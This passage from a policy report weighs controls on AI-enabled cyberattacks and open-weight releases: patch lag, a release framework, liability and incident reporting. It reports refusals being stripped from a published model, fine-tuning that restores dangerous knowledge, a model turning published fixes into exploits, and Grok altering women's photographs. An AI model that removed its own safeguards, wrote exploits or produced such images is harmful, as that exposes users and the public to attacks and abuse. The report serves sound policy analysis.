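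Defenders did fix flaws in that time. The first flaws that Mythos Preview found included a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, and the developers of both programs fixed them. Later in April, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws the model had found, compared with 22 fixed after an earlier collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6. The difference suggests that the newer model helped a great deal, although Mozilla may also have searched more of the code the second time. Epoch AI's review in June, however, found a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an uncertain practical gain in finding them.

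Repairing flaws takes longer than finding them. At the launch, Anthropic said that maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had discovered. Someone has to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it does not break anything, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Users then have to install the update, so a count of repaired flaws overstates how many computers are safe. Until they do, an attacker can study the published fix, as Epoch AI showed when GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's fixes into working attacks.

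The buffer also helps some defenders much more than others. Anthropic decided who could take part and chose organisations whose repairs would protect many people. A small startup that uses Firefox or Linux benefits from those repairs without being a member, but flaws in its own code stay hidden unless it can search for them with another model.

Seven months was a long buffer by recent standards. Open models usually lag by about four months, which is short for a bank and probably far too short for a hospital with old equipment. Defenders could gain time by preparing before an ability appears, for instance by agreeing who gets access and paying maintainers to handle a sudden wave of reports.

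### Checks before the weights are out

A developer can control an open-weight model only until it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026 on behalf of Z.ai and Concordia AI, describes how a developer should decide whether to publish them. It covers only models whose dangerous abilities are close to the frontier.

The developer first tests the worst version that others could make from the model, by removing its safeguards and fine-tuning it for harmful tasks. This matters because existing safeguards are fragile. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back dangerous knowledge that developers had tried to make a model forget. The developer then compares the result with what people can already do using other tools, and considers four dimensions together.

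| Dimension | What the developer considers | How publishing the weights changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model and who supervises them | The developer can neither choose nor see the setting |
| Threat source | Who or what might cause harm | Everyone gets the model at once, and one expert can share an altered copy with many others |
| Enabling capability | What the model could do without safeguards | Fine-tuning can bring out more than the released version shows |
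| Societal resilience | How well society can resist the harm and recover | Defenders can adapt the model too, but attackers may be faster |

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that danger society can absorb. If the danger is clearly acceptable, the model is in a green zone and the developer can publish it. In a yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by limiting it to vetted researchers or offering access through an API. In a red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

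The framework leaves the hardest decision to the developer. It sets no numerical limit for any dimension and recommends a "holistic judgment" of all four. Two careful companies could place the same model in different zones, and a company in a hurry could convince itself that its model belongs in the green zone. Tse and colleagues recommend an outside audit for models that exceed the closed frontier, but only standard tests and shared guidance for models that equal it. Kimi K3.1 Pro might have fallen into this second group. About a month after the weights came out, AISI published its finding that the model matched Mythos 5 in simulated attacks.

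Resilience is also hard to apply. Under the framework, the same model may be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a vulnerable one, but a developer cannot publish weights in only one country. If it judges by the best-prepared users, it exposes everyone else to a risk they cannot absorb, and if it judges by the least prepared, it may never publish a strong model. Tse and colleagues do not say whose resilience should count.

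Z.ai had tried a similar process before the framework appeared. In August, citing the dangers of GLM-5.3, it let vetted security partners examine the model first. It then widened access and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 August that many people feared the larger version would bring a new era of AI-powered attacks. By 31 August, 17 days after Z.ai's statement about the staged release, Abliteration was selling a version with most of the refusals removed. The partners' tests may have taught Z.ai and its users something useful, but it took days or weeks at most after publication for most of the model's refusals to be removed.

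Tse and colleagues call removing dangerous material from the training data one of the most durable defences available, because a user cannot reactivate something the model never learned. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models corrected afterwards, and did no worse at unrelated tasks. However, a user can still give the model dangerous documents to read, and researchers do not yet know exactly which material produces which ability. Filtering also has to happen before the main training run, so a startup that adapts somebody else's model can no longer do it.

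### Liability

Lawsuits have changed products more clearly than they have established who is responsible. Character.AI added protections after Megan Garcia sued it, though regulators and journalists were soon pressuring it too. The case ended in a settlement, which set no precedent.

Responsibility is even less settled for open weights. Tse and colleagues leave open who should answer for harm done with a model that somebody else has modified. The British trade mark ruling on Stability AI partly answers this, because it held the company liable only for services it controlled. If courts applied the same reasoning to other harms, a startup could reduce its legal risk by publishing a model instead of hosting it, even though hosting is what allows it to prevent abuse.

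A new EU directive will make some claims easier for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, like any other product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers psychological harm if a doctor can recognise it as a medical condition. A violation of privacy is not enough on its own, so many of the women whose photographs Grok altered would probably have no claim.

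Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for defects in the product, even if the flaw came from a model that volunteers published. As with all liability, though, this does little to deter a startup with no money to lose or an anonymous developer whom nobody can find.

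### Incident reporting

Incident reporting helps only if someone learns of the incident and is required to report it. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's law will require reports within 72 hours. Neither scheme has produced public results yet, and California's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027.

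The definitions exclude the most common kinds of harm. SB 53 covers events such as deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or by a loss of control over a model. It would not have covered Grok's images, and probably not Character.AI's conversations. California's law on companion chatbots partly fills this gap by requiring operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts will show how many users were in distress, but not whether the chatbot made it worse.

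The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what users do with it, so it may have nothing to report. It can only watch for indirect signs, such as altered copies on public websites or similar abuse of hosted models. A hosting company sees more but usually has no duty to tell the developer or a regulator.

The order against Fable 5 came three days after the model's release, the fastest known response to a reported problem. It also revealed that nobody had agreed how to judge whether a way around a model's safeguards was serious enough to justify a shutdown. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores each method on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. A government could use such a scale to choose between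 a warning, a repair and a withdrawal. However, the companies drafting the scale have an interest in setting a high threshold for intervention, because it scores their own models.

### Which controls reach which startups

Hosted products are the easiest to control because a company, a supplier or a court can still change them. The table separates startups that host their own model from those that publish weights, adapt a published model or rent one. "None" means no control of that kind affects the startup in practice.

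No row in the table covers a person who already has the files. Once someone has downloaded a small model with its safeguards removed, only the police can intervene, and usually only after that person has harmed somebody. A startup that gives away altered models anonymously is almost as hard to control, because it has no customers, payments or address, and a website hosting its files can delete them only after others have copied them.

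| Control | Hosts its own model | Publishes weights | Adapts a published model | Rents a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Works within hours | None once the files are out | Works for its own service, none for files it has shared | Works within hours, and the supplier can also do it |
| Trade and purchasing limits | Affect foreign companies and their customers | Affect businesses and agencies, hardly any home users | Would affect sales to the US government if the bills pass | Would affect sales to the US government if it rents a restricted model |
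| Pressure on intermediaries | App stores and payment firms | Websites can delete files, but copies return | Hosts, app stores and payment firms, if it sells something | Strongest, since the supplier can also cut it off |
| Early access for defenders | Works if the model is well ahead | Works only before publication | None if the ability is already public | None, the supplier decides |
| Checks before release | Voluntary for most, and can continue afterwards | Voluntary for most, and the last chance to act | Voluntary for most, and too late to filter the original training data | The supplier checks the model, but often nobody checks the product |
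| Liability | Applies if the company can pay | Unsettled when others modify the model | Applies to products it sells, none in practice if it is anonymous | Applies if the company can pay |
| Incident reporting | Frontier developers and some chatbots | Frontier developers, who may never learn of the harm | None for most | Companion chatbots in California from 2027, none for most others |
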